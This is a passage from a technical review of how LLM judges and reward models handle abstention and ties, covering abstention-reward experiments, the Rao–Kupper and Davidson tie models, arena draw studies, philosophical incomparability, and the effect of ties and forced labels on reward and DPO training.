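Another approach is to penalize abstention on answerable questions. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on questions of which about 30% had no answer, for example because a necessary number was missing. On the unanswerable questions, "I don't know" earned 0.3, plus another 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and "I don't know" carried a penalty, whose size the researchers varied.

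| Version | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Without a penalty, the model abstained on more than a third of the questions it could have attempted. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of this excess abstention, and doubling the penalty changed little. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to abstain without performing worse on answerable questions. That is true relative to the original model, but it was about ten percentage points less accurate than the version that never saw an unanswerable question in training.

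This reward depends on whether the *question* has an answer, not on whether the *model* knows it. On a question that is clearly answerable, a wrong guess costs nothing and "I don't know" costs up to 1, so a model with no idea should always guess. If u is the probability that the question has no answer, p the chance of being right if it does, and v the expected reward for a justified abstention, then with a penalty of 1 the model should abstain only when

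u × v > (1 − u) × (1 + p).

A model that can't answer (p = 0) but would explain the problem correctly (v = 1) should abstain if it thinks the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable. If it can't explain what is missing, v falls to 0.3 and it should abstain only if it is at least 77% sure the question is unanswerable. For a judge, this sort of reward would encourage abstention when the guidelines don't settle the case, but not when the judge lacks the knowledge to apply them.

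Plain "unclear" buttons don't record why someone pressed them, a problem that the reward for explanations addresses. According to an LLM judge, the final model both abstained and correctly identified the missing information on 55% of unanswerable questions. The model seems to have learned this mostly by imitating example explanations before reinforcement learning. The figure was 8.5% without those examples and 50% without the reward for explanations.

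### Training the model or filtering its answers

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared training a model to abstain with withholding its doubtful answers afterwards. They used Qwen3-14B and short factual questions from the TriviaQA dataset. A right answer scored 1 − τ, an error lost τ and an abstention scored 0, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right exceeded τ. They tested thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which they had used in training.

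For the simplest filter, the researchers asked the original model whether its own answer was true and converted its response into a probability using 500 checked answers. They also trained a modified copy of the model, the selector, to predict whether a proposed answer to a question was correct. At the 65% threshold, both showed about 40% of the answers, with an error rate of 23% for the filter and 16% for the selector. At 85%, the filter showed only two of the 2,000 answers, while the selector showed 21%, with an error rate of 11%.

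Training the model itself to abstain was less successful than using the selector. On average, the best of four versions answered 28% of questions with an error rate of 22%, while the selector answered 31% with an error rate of 14.5%. The average score improved when the penalty in training matched the threshold stated in the prompt instead of staying fixed, but it got worse in one of the three repetitions, and the result was compatible with no effect. When the stated threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions the models answered fell by only about two percentage points, whether or not the penalty had varied in training.

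This supports choosing the threshold after the model has answered, but the comparison between the two approaches isn't fair. The selector learned from 2,000 questions and each reinforcement learning run from 504, because those runs were much slower. Terven and colleagues note that their results don't rule out teaching abstention through reinforcement learning.

The selector also did poorly on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. It showed 9.5% of the answers, and an automatic comparison with the answer key marked 43% of those wrong. Its average score was slightly below zero, so abstaining on every question would have been better. A human check found that some of the answers marked wrong were correct, but the corrected score was still just below zero. A selector trained on one kind of question may not be reliable on another.

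### From answering questions to judging

All of these abstention runs trained models to answer questions, not to judge cases. The threshold formula applies to any decision, but it is less certain that training would produce the intended behaviour in a judge.

Bottman and Oblomkov come closest to testing this in an experiment where two small models judged whether Python programs were correct. The models had no "can't tell" option, but the verdict "correct" played a similar role. It earned a fixed reward whether or not the program had a bug, to imitate a developer whose tests miss some bugs. "Buggy" earned a different amount, and only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed.

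Before this training, one of the models caught 66% of the buggy programs and passed 80% of the correct ones. When reporting a bug was worth on average 5% less than the safe verdict, the model ended up calling every program correct. When it was worth twice as much, the model caught 74% of the bugs and still passed 79% of the correct programs. When it was worth three times as much, the model caught 93% but passed only 45%. The other model showed the same pattern, though each setting was run only once. A judge that can abstain would probably be just as sensitive to the reward for abstaining.

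In pairwise judging, where the only answers are A and B, TruthRL's reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error would never make abstaining the better choice. To fix this, the developer only has to raise the penalty for errors.

The answer key is harder to replace when the judge compares two chatbot responses. A developer can check answers to mathematics or factual questions, but often has only other people's verdicts to check a comparison against. The p in the formula then becomes the chance of agreeing with whichever label the dataset contains. If labelers split evenly on a pair, the judge should abstain at any threshold above 50%, which seems reasonable. But if most labelers prefer longer responses, the reward will train the judge to be confident about that preference.

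Disagreement between labelers also limits how far a judge can improve. The mathematics model with a penalty of 2.9 kept answering because training raised its accuracy from 70% to over 75%. A judge that agrees with labelers 70% of the time, on pairs where labelers often disagree with each other, may have very little room to improve. A penalty of 4 would then require an average accuracy of 80%, which training could not reach, and the judge might stop deciding even the easy cases. A developer should therefore measure the judge's starting accuracy and how well labelers agree with each other before choosing a penalty.

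The selector avoids this risk because its training contains no reward for abstaining. It reads a question and an answer and estimates whether the answer is right, which makes it a judge in a narrow sense. A developer could train a pairwise judge in the same way, to predict which response labelers prefer and with what probability, and then withhold verdicts whose probability falls below a chosen threshold. The results on NQ-Open suggest that the developer should recheck the threshold whenever they apply the judge to a new kind of case.

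## What does a tie mean, and how is it modelled?

A judge trained to predict labelers' preferences also has to predict when they will answer "tie", which the plain Bradley–Terry model can't do. Even when two responses have identical scores, it gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, which leaves no probability for a tie.

Statisticians have two classical ways to model ties, one from Rao and Kupper (1967) and the other from Davidson (1970). In both, the probability of each outcome still depends on the rewards only through their margin, d = r(A) − r(B).

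### A threshold and a geometric mean

Rao and Kupper started from the limits of perception. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, they reasoned that some judges "may not be able to express any real preference" when a difference is small. Suppose the judge's impression of the difference is d plus some random noise. The judge picks A if the impression is above a threshold η, picks B if it is below −η, and otherwise answers "tie". With the kind of noise that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and with ν = exp(η), this gives

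P(A) = 1 / (1 + ν exp(−d))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + ν exp(d))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B).

Davidson started from a rule about choice, which says that the ratio of P(A) to P(B) should depend only on the two scores, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model, where the ratio is exp(d). Davidson then made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win chances, √(P(A) × P(B)). If κ sets how common ties are, the result is

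P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d) + 2κ exp(−d/2))

P(B) = exp(−d) × P(A)

P(tie) = 2κ exp(−d/2) × P(A).

Chen, Yang and colleagues assume that equal items tie half the time, so ν is 3 and κ is 1. When the margin d is 1, exp(−d) is about 0.37 and exp(−d/2) is about 0.61. Rao and Kupper's formula then gives A a chance of winning of 1 / (1 + 3 × 0.37), or 0.48, and Davidson's gives 1 / (1 + 0.37 + 2 × 0.61), or 0.39.

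| Margin | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Rao–Kupper | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 1 | Davidson | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 3 | Rao–Kupper | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Davidson | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

As the margin grows, the probability of a tie falls much more slowly under Davidson's model. The two models also split the remaining verdicts differently. At a margin of 1, A wins 73% of them under Davidson's model, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but 81% under Rao and Kupper's. This is because Rao and Kupper's threshold turns weak impressions into ties, and weak impressions make up a larger share of those favouring B.

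In Rao and Kupper's account, a tie means the judge failed to notice a difference. That is closer to an abstention than to a judgment that the two responses are equally good. A cautious judge therefore reports more ties than a bold one, as in the earlier example with weights.

Many rating systems have no explicit model of ties and count each one as half a win for both sides. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019) show in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* that this treats ties as if the judge compared the two items twice, independently, and declared a winner only if the same one won both times. If A wins each comparison with probability p, the chance of a tie is 2p(1 − p), which is one half for equal items. Apart from the scale of the scores, this is Davidson's model with κ = 1. Counting half-wins therefore builds in a particular tie rate, whether or not it matches the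 data, and Szczecinski and Djebbi propose a version of Elo with an adjustable rate.

### Do close contests produce more ties?

Both formulas assume that ties become more common as the margin shrinks. Tang and colleagues examined this assumption using three sets of arena votes: about 106,000 on text chatbots, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that interpret images.

They went through the votes in order, using the current ratings to predict each result (a win, a loss or a draw) before updating them. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws, although they still had to predict the draws. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.5% to 3.0% of its original value, depending on which of four rating systems they used, whereas it should have fallen if a draw is good evidence that two models are equal. The Elo system improved the most, from 42.8% to 45.1% on the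 image models. Skipping the same number of updates at random hardly changed the accuracy, so the improvement didn't come merely from updating less often.

But the gains are small and show only that the usual way of updating after a draw is unhelpful. Draws could still contain information that a better model would use. TrueSkill, the only one of the four systems with a built-in threshold for draws, improved the least when draws were ignored.

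Tang and colleagues linked draws to very easy or highly objective questions using 3,000 of the text votes. GPT-4.1 rated the question in each vote from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Only questions rated 0 led to significantly more draws, while the most subjective ones led to fewer.

Tang and colleagues also grouped the votes by the gap between the two models' ratings and calculated a risk ratio, which compares how often draws occurred in different groups. The ratio stayed close to 1 for about nine tenths of the votes and fell only slightly, to between 0.89 and 0.96, for the largest gaps. They conclude that draws mostly don't mean that the models are equally good.

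However, the classical formulas also predict that the draw rate changes little with the rating gap. In a separate study of unchanged models on Chatbot Arena, Chen and colleagues found that the stronger model won 66.7% of the decisive votes. With the settings used above, Rao and Kupper's model predicts that a pair with those odds will tie 48% of the time and Davidson's predicts 49%, compared with 50% for two equal models. Even if the stronger model won 80% of the decisive votes, the formulas would predict ties 42–44% of the time. A nearly flat relationship between rating gaps and draws is therefore only weak evidence against either formula.

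The test also measures closeness between models' ratings, which average over all kinds of questions, rather than between the two responses the voter read. A strong model and a weak one will both say Paris if asked for the capital of France, and a voter can reasonably call that a draw, but two equally rated models may write very different poems. If voters declare a draw when two responses are nearly the same, they should do so more often on easy and objective questions. The extra draws on those questions therefore fit Rao and Kupper's idea quite well. Testing it properly would require a separate measure of how good each response is.

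Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found stronger evidence against the simple formulas when they fitted both to Chatbot Arena votes in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. With a single parameter for how common ties are, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. They then gave each pair of chatbots its own parameter, the sum of a contribution from each chatbot, and the errors fell by a factor of about 100. Extra parameters always improve the fit, but an improvement this large suggests that some pairs tie much more often than their ratings would predict. One possible reason is that some chatbots give similar responses.

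Ties can also come from the way the judge has to answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 scored responses one at a time from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 66.5% of score comparisons were ties. The researchers then took 3,662 tied pairs in which a reference measure favoured one response, showed GPT-5 both responses together, and let it answer A, B or "tie". It chose a side 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. Most of those ties reflected the coarse scores and not an inability to tell the responses apart.

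### Equal, or impossible to rank?

Very different pairs of responses can have a margin near zero. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) lists examples from a public dataset scored by ten reward models, including two pairs whose average margin was almost exactly zero. In one, a user wants help planning an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. In the other pair, a user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. One response lists several interpretations, while the other is a rambling paragraph about poverty and homelessness.

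The two questions about running look like a real tie. The *Oliver Twist* responses differ in so many ways that a labeler might not know how to compare them, but that is no reason to think they are equally good. The standard deviation of the ten reward models' margins was also higher for the *Oliver Twist* pair (0.36) than for the running pair (0.22).

Philosophers test whether two options are equally good by slightly improving one of them. Suppose a labeler finds A neither better nor worse than B. Someone then corrects a spelling mistake in A, and the labeler prefers the corrected version, A+, to A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B. If the labeler still can't rank A+ against B, then A and B were not equally good.

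The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces this reasoning about preferences to the 1950s. Its best-known example, from Joseph Raz, is a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Making the legal career slightly better would not settle the choice, although it should if the two careers were exactly equal in value.

Philosophers disagree about what the test reveals. One view is that the person doesn't know which option is better, and that more knowledge would settle it. Another is that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", with no definite answer in borderline cases. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that the test can't distinguish this vagueness from true incomparability. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, defends a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called "on a par". In Chang's example,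 neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are too different to be equally creative. They can still be compared, since a mediocre sculptor would clearly be less creative than Mozart.

A designer doesn't have to settle this debate, but it affects whether the usual remedies, more evidence and a clearer guideline, can break a tie. If two responses are on a par or can't be compared at all, neither remedy will produce a ranking. A judge may still be able to rank them on a narrower question, such as which is more accurate.

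Under Rao and Kupper's model, a tie can also survive a small improvement to one response because the judge doesn't notice the difference. If responses A and B have equal scores and a small improvement raises A's by 0.2, the chance of a tie falls only from 50.0% to 49.6%. The labeler may still prefer the improved version, A+, to A, because a corrected spelling mistake is easy to see when everything else is identical. If A+ and B still tie, A and B may not be exactly equal, but one small improvement doesn't distinguish responses that are nearly equal from ones that are impossible to rank.

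Larger improvements can help separate these explanations. For nearly equal responses, raising A's score by 3 should cut the chance of a tie to 11%. If labelers remain undecided after several improvements they agree are substantial, a threshold of perception is a poor explanation. No arena or preference dataset described so far includes such a test, although a developer could create improved versions of a sample of responses with fairly little effort.

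Evaluators can often skip the test by asking labelers directly, but the form has to offer separate answers for "equally good" and "can't decide". *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a prompt in which an LLM judge has to answer "D" both when two outputs are equally good and when it can't decide between them, so nobody can tell afterwards which one a "D" meant.

### Gambles that people can't rank

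Economists call a person's preferences *incomplete* if the person can't rank some pairs of options and doesn't find them equally good either. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, looked for such preferences by asking 639 people online to compare simple gambles, such as one paying $14 if a dictionary's word of the day was not a verb and $2 if it was. In one part of the experiment, people could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

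To encourage honest answers, the researchers used each person's rankings to estimate which gamble that person would prefer in a new comparison, and based some payments on the estimate. They excluded "don't know" answers from the estimate, so people had a reason to give one when a guess might make the estimate less accurate. People received few details about how the estimate worked, so this doesn't guarantee honesty, but almost nobody who avoided "don't know" gave distrust as the reason.

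Of the participants, 39% said they didn't know at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. They called two different gambles equal about 4.5% of the time. They used the two answers differently. When a gamble appeared against itself, 93% of people called the two exactly the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. The gambles that people couldn't rank also had more dissimilar payoffs than the ones they called equal, whereas one would expect the opposite if "don't know" were just another way of reporting a small difference.

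Lack of information doesn't seem to be the main reason people say they don't know. In another version of their experiment, Nielsen and Rigotti told people the exact probability of each outcome, and 37% still said it at least once. These people seem to have been unsure how much risk they wanted to take. A labeler can likewise understand two responses perfectly and still not know how much friendliness makes up for a lack of detail.

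Many people called two options equal when they lacked the information to compare them. Nielsen and Rigotti asked 200 people to compare two gambles that each paid $14 in one case and an unknown amount in the other. Only 36% said they didn't know, while 51% called the gambles exactly the same. Calling them the same is defensible if a person has no reason to expect either unknown amount to be larger. But a form will then record some missing evidence as a tie, even if it has separate buttons for "tie" and "don't know".

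The same 639 people also had to choose between the gambles without being able to call them equal or say they didn't know. They then made circular choices much more often, picking A over B, B over C and C over A. Indifference and incomplete preferences could explain about a third of these contradictions. Even when people had reported a preference, they reversed it in the forced version 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choice probably approximates people's tastes fairly well in simple decisions, because people were rarely unable to rank the gambles. They expect it to do worse in complex decisions, which would include most comparisons of long chatbot responses.

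Other experiments suggest that direct questions may understate both answers. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) reports that about half of its participants made choices that fit incomplete preferences, and that "intransitive indifference" can't explain the pattern. Economists use that term for cases where a judge ties A with B and B with C but can tell A from C, as happens when the judge has a threshold like Rao and Kupper's.

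*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) measured indifference through people's choices, without asking them about it. The 138 participants saw sets of gift cards and could choose more than one option. Anyone who chose everything on offer would receive one of the options at random, which is harmless if they are all equally good but risky for someone with a favourite. Given two options, people chose both 16% of the time. This is more than three times as often as Nielsen and Rigotti's participants called two gambles equal, though the rates aren't directly comparable because the rewards were different. People who couldn't rank the cards may also have chosen both, since switching to an option they had left out would have cost them money. The method can't identify these people because it relies on the assumption that everyone can rank all the options.

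### Both good and both bad

Answers such as "both good" and "both bad" don't say whether two responses are equal. They compare each response with a standard instead of with the other one. Chen and colleagues model the "both are bad" button on Chatbot Arena with a threshold t for acceptable quality. If q(A) and q(B) are the quality of the two responses as the voter sees them, the voter rejects both when

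max(q(A), q(B)) < t.

By the same logic, a voter would call both responses good when the worse one reaches the threshold. In either case, the voter may still have a preference. If one summary of a report gets a date wrong and another invents half of the findings, both are unacceptable, but the first is clearly better. If one response is false and the other insults the user, both are bad and the voter may be unable to rank them. Two identical refusals of a harmless request are equally bad.

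The formulas in this section all depend only on the margin, so they cannot represent these answers. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the chances of A, B and a tie unchanged, even if that would turn two terrible responses into two excellent ones. To learn from "both bad", a reward model needs a fixed point on its scale that separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. If a developer counts "both bad" as an ordinary tie, training pulls the two scores together and removes any preference between the responses.

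Studies of draws can also mix these meanings. Over the whole period that Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% of Arena votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Their combined share, 35.7%, is in the same range as the share of draws in Tang and colleagues' datasets. Tang and colleagues divide all results into wins, losses and draws, so their draws may well include both kinds. If so, some draws on easy questions probably mean "both good", and some on hard questions mean "both bad". LLM judges may handle the distinction differently from people. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie, including when both responses were poor, on only 4.25% of single-turn questions from Arena.

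Votes of "both are bad" on unchanged models became more common over time, but ties did not, apparently because voters' standards rose. Chen and colleagues followed 14 pairs of unchanged models that voters often judged in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. It also rose when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, by an estimated 2.3 percentage points a month. The prompts could differ, but adjusting for their content barely changed this result. An analyst who counted both answers as draws could therefore mistake rising standards for greater difficulty in telling the models apart.

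Because the standard rose similarly for most models, an evaluator can partly correct for it. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the votes on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. The correction works only if the platform keeps some unchanged models in use and records "both are bad" separately from ties.

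## How do ties, skipped pairs and forced labels change the learned reward?

When labelers can't settle a pair, developers usually discard it, label it 50–50, keep the response a labeler picked when forced to choose, or use a formula that gives ties their own probability. Large developers often discard these pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that Llama 3's developers removed pairs of similar responses before preference training. Qwen2's developers kept only the responses that a reward model ranked highest and lowest.

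### How each treatment moves the margin

Training changes the scores in small steps. If P is the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins and w is the weight the label puts on A (1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie), each step pushes the margin with a force of

w − P.

The table shows the force when A already leads by 1 or by 3. A negative force narrows the margin. The last two rows use the classical tie formulas, set so that equal responses tie half the time.

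| Treatment | Force at a margin of 1 | Force at a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the pair | 0 | 0 |
| Keep A as the forced winner | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| Keep B as the forced winner | −0.73 | −0.95 |
| Label it 50–50 | −0.23 | −0.45 |
| Model the tie (Davidson) | −0.12 | −0.32 |
| Model the tie (Rao–Kupper) | −0.37 | −0.85 |

When forced labelers guess at random, their guesses match a 50–50 label only when averaged over many labels. Most pairs get only a few, and a large network can memorise a single guess. If the margin is already zero, a 50–50 label doesn't change it, but a random guess pushes it up or down with a gradient of size 0.5.

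A 50–50 label discards any information in a forced guess. Suppose labelers who would have said "tie" pick the better response 65% of the time when forced to choose. Their labels push the reward margin towards 0.62, which corresponds to a 65% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula, while a 50–50 label would pull it to zero. If the labelers instead tend to pick the longer response, their forced labels teach the reward model to prefer length, and the 50–50 label is safer.

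Labeling a tie 50–50 is equivalent to using Davidson's formula with κ = 1, as is counting a tie as half a win in rating systems. Davidson's formula and 50–50 labels produce the same ranking, but every margin is half as large with 50–50 labels.

### Do forced guesses shrink the reward?

Liu and colleagues proved that forced choice can make a reward model understate the differences between responses. They assume that labelers follow Rao and Kupper's formula, with its threshold parameter ν, and toss a fair coin whenever they would have called a tie. If the true margin is d, a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data of this kind learns a margin of

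d + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²) exp(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν exp(−d))].

The added term always pulls the margin between two responses towards zero but never reverses their order. With ν = 3, the loss never exceeds 0.51. The table compares this with discarding ties and also gives results for labelers who follow Davidson's formula.

| True margin | How labelers behave | Learned from coin tosses or 50–50 labels | Learned after discarding ties |
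|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rao–Kupper | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| 3 | Rao–Kupper | 2.54 | 3.98 |
| 1 | Davidson | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Davidson | 1.50 | 3.00 |

Discarding ties can exaggerate differences in reward, while labelling them by coin toss or as 50–50 understates those differences. If every difference shrank in the same proportion, the developer could compensate when training the language model. Under Rao and Kupper's formula, small differences shrink by about 25% and a difference of 3 by 15%. This uneven shrinkage is harder to undo, but still fairly mild.

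The proof depends heavily on the coin toss. If forced labelers instead follow their impression of the difference, even when it falls below Rao and Kupper's threshold, they will choose A with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, and the learned margin will be correct whatever the threshold. At a true margin of 1, they would be right on about 62% of the pairs they would otherwise have called ties. Peirce and Jastrow's guesses, and those of the workers who counted dots, were about as accurate or better. The theory behind the proof is therefore also a good argument for forced choice, as long as labelers follow their impressions of quality and not some other cue.

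Liu and colleagues also tested tie models experimentally. They had no ties marked by people, so they asked two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, whether the responses in each of over 160,000 pairs were equally good. Llama labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen labeled 3,553, about four times as many. By either count, ties made up at most about 2% of the data.

With so few ties, the researchers expected almost no effect from training on the whole dataset, so they built smaller training sets with a higher share of ties. They used one of the two models to label the ties and the other to judge the results. The more ties the training set contained, the more often the tie-aware version beat ordinary training. It won most often when every pair was a tie, but that is an extreme test because ordinary training then learns only from pairs that a judge has labeled equal. The advantage was smaller with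 the labels from Qwen, which labeled ties more freely.

### Simulated teachers who skip or call a tie

In earlier work, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) trained simulated robots to walk or handle objects, using simulated teachers that compared short clips of the robots' behaviour. The researchers had defined the true reward, so they could measure each robot's performance against it.

One teacher always chose the clip with the higher total reward, however small the difference. A second did the same but gave a 50–50 label when the difference was less than a tenth of what the robot currently earned in a clip of that length. A third skipped some pairs, and a fourth chose the wrong clip 10% of the time.

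On the hard task of making a four-legged robot walk, the teachers who called ties or skipped pairs produced robots that walked better than those trained by the teacher who gave perfect forced answers. One plausible reason is that a perfect answer about two nearly identical clips still pushes their scores apart, while a 50–50 label keeps them close. The robots often did poorly with the teacher who made mistakes. They also did poorly with a fifth teacher, who chose at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities and so made most of its errors on close pairs.

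Lee and colleagues at one point describe the skipped pairs as showing similar behaviour, but their algorithm skips a pair when neither clip reaches a minimum reward. This teacher is never unsure and behaves more like a Chatbot Arena voter who presses "both are bad", so its success is weak evidence about labelers who skip because they can't decide.

The experiment also leaves out the most relevant teacher, one who is unsure about close pairs and may decline them. The fifth teacher resembles a forced human labeler, but Lee and colleagues compared it with a perfect judge, not with an equally uncertain judge who could abstain. To cope with wrong labels, they tried softening every label slightly, which barely helped. Christiano and colleagues had done much the same by assuming that 10% of answers were random.

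Ties seem to be useful when the learning algorithm chooses which pairs the teacher compares. When the algorithm chose the pairs on which its reward model was least certain, the teacher who could call ties did so more often than with other selection methods. The robots performed better despite learning from fewer decisive labels. This doesn't isolate the value of a tie, because the uncertain pairs may also have had the most informative decisive answers.

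### Training a language model on ties

Developers can also train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO defines a response's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of producing it to the starting model's, plus a term that cancels in comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting one. DPO normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but Chen, Yang and colleagues replaced it with the two tie formulas.

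They had no human-judged ties either, so they constructed some. A model translated each Chinese sentence into English 32 times, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored the results against a human translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, in which the slightly higher-scoring one counted as the winner for ordinary training. This produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind.

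For summaries of online posts, the researchers first trained a model with ordinary DPO on human comparisons. They then counted the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie, which made about 15% of the pairs ties. To check these ties, they swapped the winner and loser in each and trained again. The result hardly changed (a 60.9% win rate against human summaries, compared with 58.6%), as expected if the order within these pairs contained little information.

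The table shows the best result for each kind of training across several values of β. Distance is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output has moved from the starting model's. The translation results exclude one run that scored 67.7 by producing repetitive text three times as long as the human translations.

| Training data | Translation quality (distance) | Summary win rate (distance) |
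|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.6 (0) | 37.5% (0) |
| Clear pairs only | 67.1 (29) | 71.5% (57) |
| Clear pairs, plus ties treated as wins | 66.6 (18) | 69.5% (71) |
| Clear pairs, plus ties under Rao–Kupper | 67.1 (12) | 68.0% (12) |
| Clear pairs, plus ties under Davidson | 67.1 (13) | 71.5% (54) |

Treating ties as wins lost about half a point of the 5.5-point gain in translation quality. Modelling the ties recovered that half point and kept the model less than half as far from its starting point. On summaries, the two tie models' best results were no higher than those from clear pairs alone, but they did better when the model stayed close to its starting point. At a distance of about 12, both tie models had a win rate of about 68%, compared with 64% for clear pairs alone at a distance of 10. Each win rate comes from 256 summaries and has a standard error of about three points, so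 the summary results are suggestive at best.

Davidson's formula with κ = 1 is equivalent to a 50–50 label, so its row also works as a test of 50–50 labels at half the value of β. A developer could probably get similar results without changing the formula.

Ties keep the model close to its starting point for a simple reason. If people prefer A with probability γ, an ideally trained DPO model multiplies the original odds of producing A instead of B by

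(γ / (1 − γ))^(1/β).

This factor is 1 for an even split, so the model should leave the odds unchanged. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.6, it is about 58. A preference that only 60% of people share can therefore change the model's behaviour a great deal, and one person's forced label looks even more decisive than a 60% majority.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also measured the margins on new Chinese–English pairs. After training on clear pairs alone with β = 0.1, the margins on tied pairs averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13, so the model gave most of these pairs a near-certain preference in one direction or the other. Adding the ties to the training data, labelled as wins, reduced the standard deviation to 4.8. Modelling them as ties reduced it to 1.3 with Rao and Kupper's formula and 2.0 with Davidson's. A discarded pair has no direct effect on the learned reward, but discarding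 all the ties leaves nothing in training to keep the margins on similar pairs small.

The benefits mostly disappeared on French–English translation, where the best BLEURT scores of all four kinds of training fell between 76.4 and 76.6. With Rao and Kupper's formula and β = 1, the translations were one and a half times as long as the human ones, and BLEU, which measures word overlap with the human translations, fell to 26, compared with 39 for clear pairs alone. Both models had moved about equally far from the starting model, so staying close to it did not prevent this failure.

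All these ties came from an automatic metric or from a model's own scores. BLEURT can give two very different translations the same score, though a person might clearly prefer one or find them hard to compare. Chen, Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no substantial preference dataset with human-marked ties existed. MultiPref now contains many such ties, so researchers could repeat the experiment with them.

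### Trade-offs and strength

An overall tie can also hide a trade-off between two qualities. In *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for image editing on more than 200,000 comparisons. Trained raters gave each edited image two scores from 1 to 4, one for how well it followed the instruction and one for visual quality. When two images tied overall but each scored higher on one quality, the researchers put the pair into the training data twice, once with each image as the winner.

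In a plain Bradley–Terry model, two opposite labels have the same effect on the margin as two 50–50 labels. EditReward predicts a separate score for each quality, but its best version averages the two before comparing the images. Judging from the description of the training loss, it doesn't seem to use which label came from which quality, so the opposing labels probably act much like an ordinary tie. Keeping the two sets of ratings separate would preserve more information and let a developer decide later how much each quality should count.

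The evidence for the method is weak. Adding the split ties improved results on three public benchmarks, on one of them from 62.2 to 64.0, but Wu and colleagues increased the training data from 130,000 to 200,000 pairs at the same time. The score on their own benchmark fell from 37.8 to 36.8.

Recording how strong each preference is can replace a tie category. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) do this in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* by asking which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, training still uses the weaker preference, but requires the margin between A and B to be at least as large as the current margin between C and D.

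Chittepu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. One gave weak and strong preferences equal representation, and the resulting model predicted new preferences best, by about eight percentage points over the nearest alternative. The other sampled at random, so strong preferences appeared more often. This model predicted preferences less accurately but wrote better responses. They conclude that improving accuracy on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones can make the trained model worse.

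That is a reason to give uncertain pairs less weight, even if forced guesses about them are better than chance. However, the preferences in this comparison came from language models' scores for each response, so a weak preference means a small difference in scores, which may not correspond to a person's hesitation.

### Should a reward model report doubt?

The models discussed so far give each response a single score, so a small margin can mean either that the responses are equally good or that people disagree about them. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works by training reward models on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, in which three to five people scored each response, and examining 500 new pairs from each dataset. Only a minority of the disagreements in either dataset involved outright errors, so more careful labelers would not have avoided most of them.

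The table gives the average probability that three Bradley–Terry reward models assigned to whichever MultiPref response they favoured. Skywork is a larger public model trained on other data. An "agreed tie" is a pair that most labelers called a tie.

| Labelers' verdict | Trained on the majority label | Trained on every label | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
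| Agreed tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

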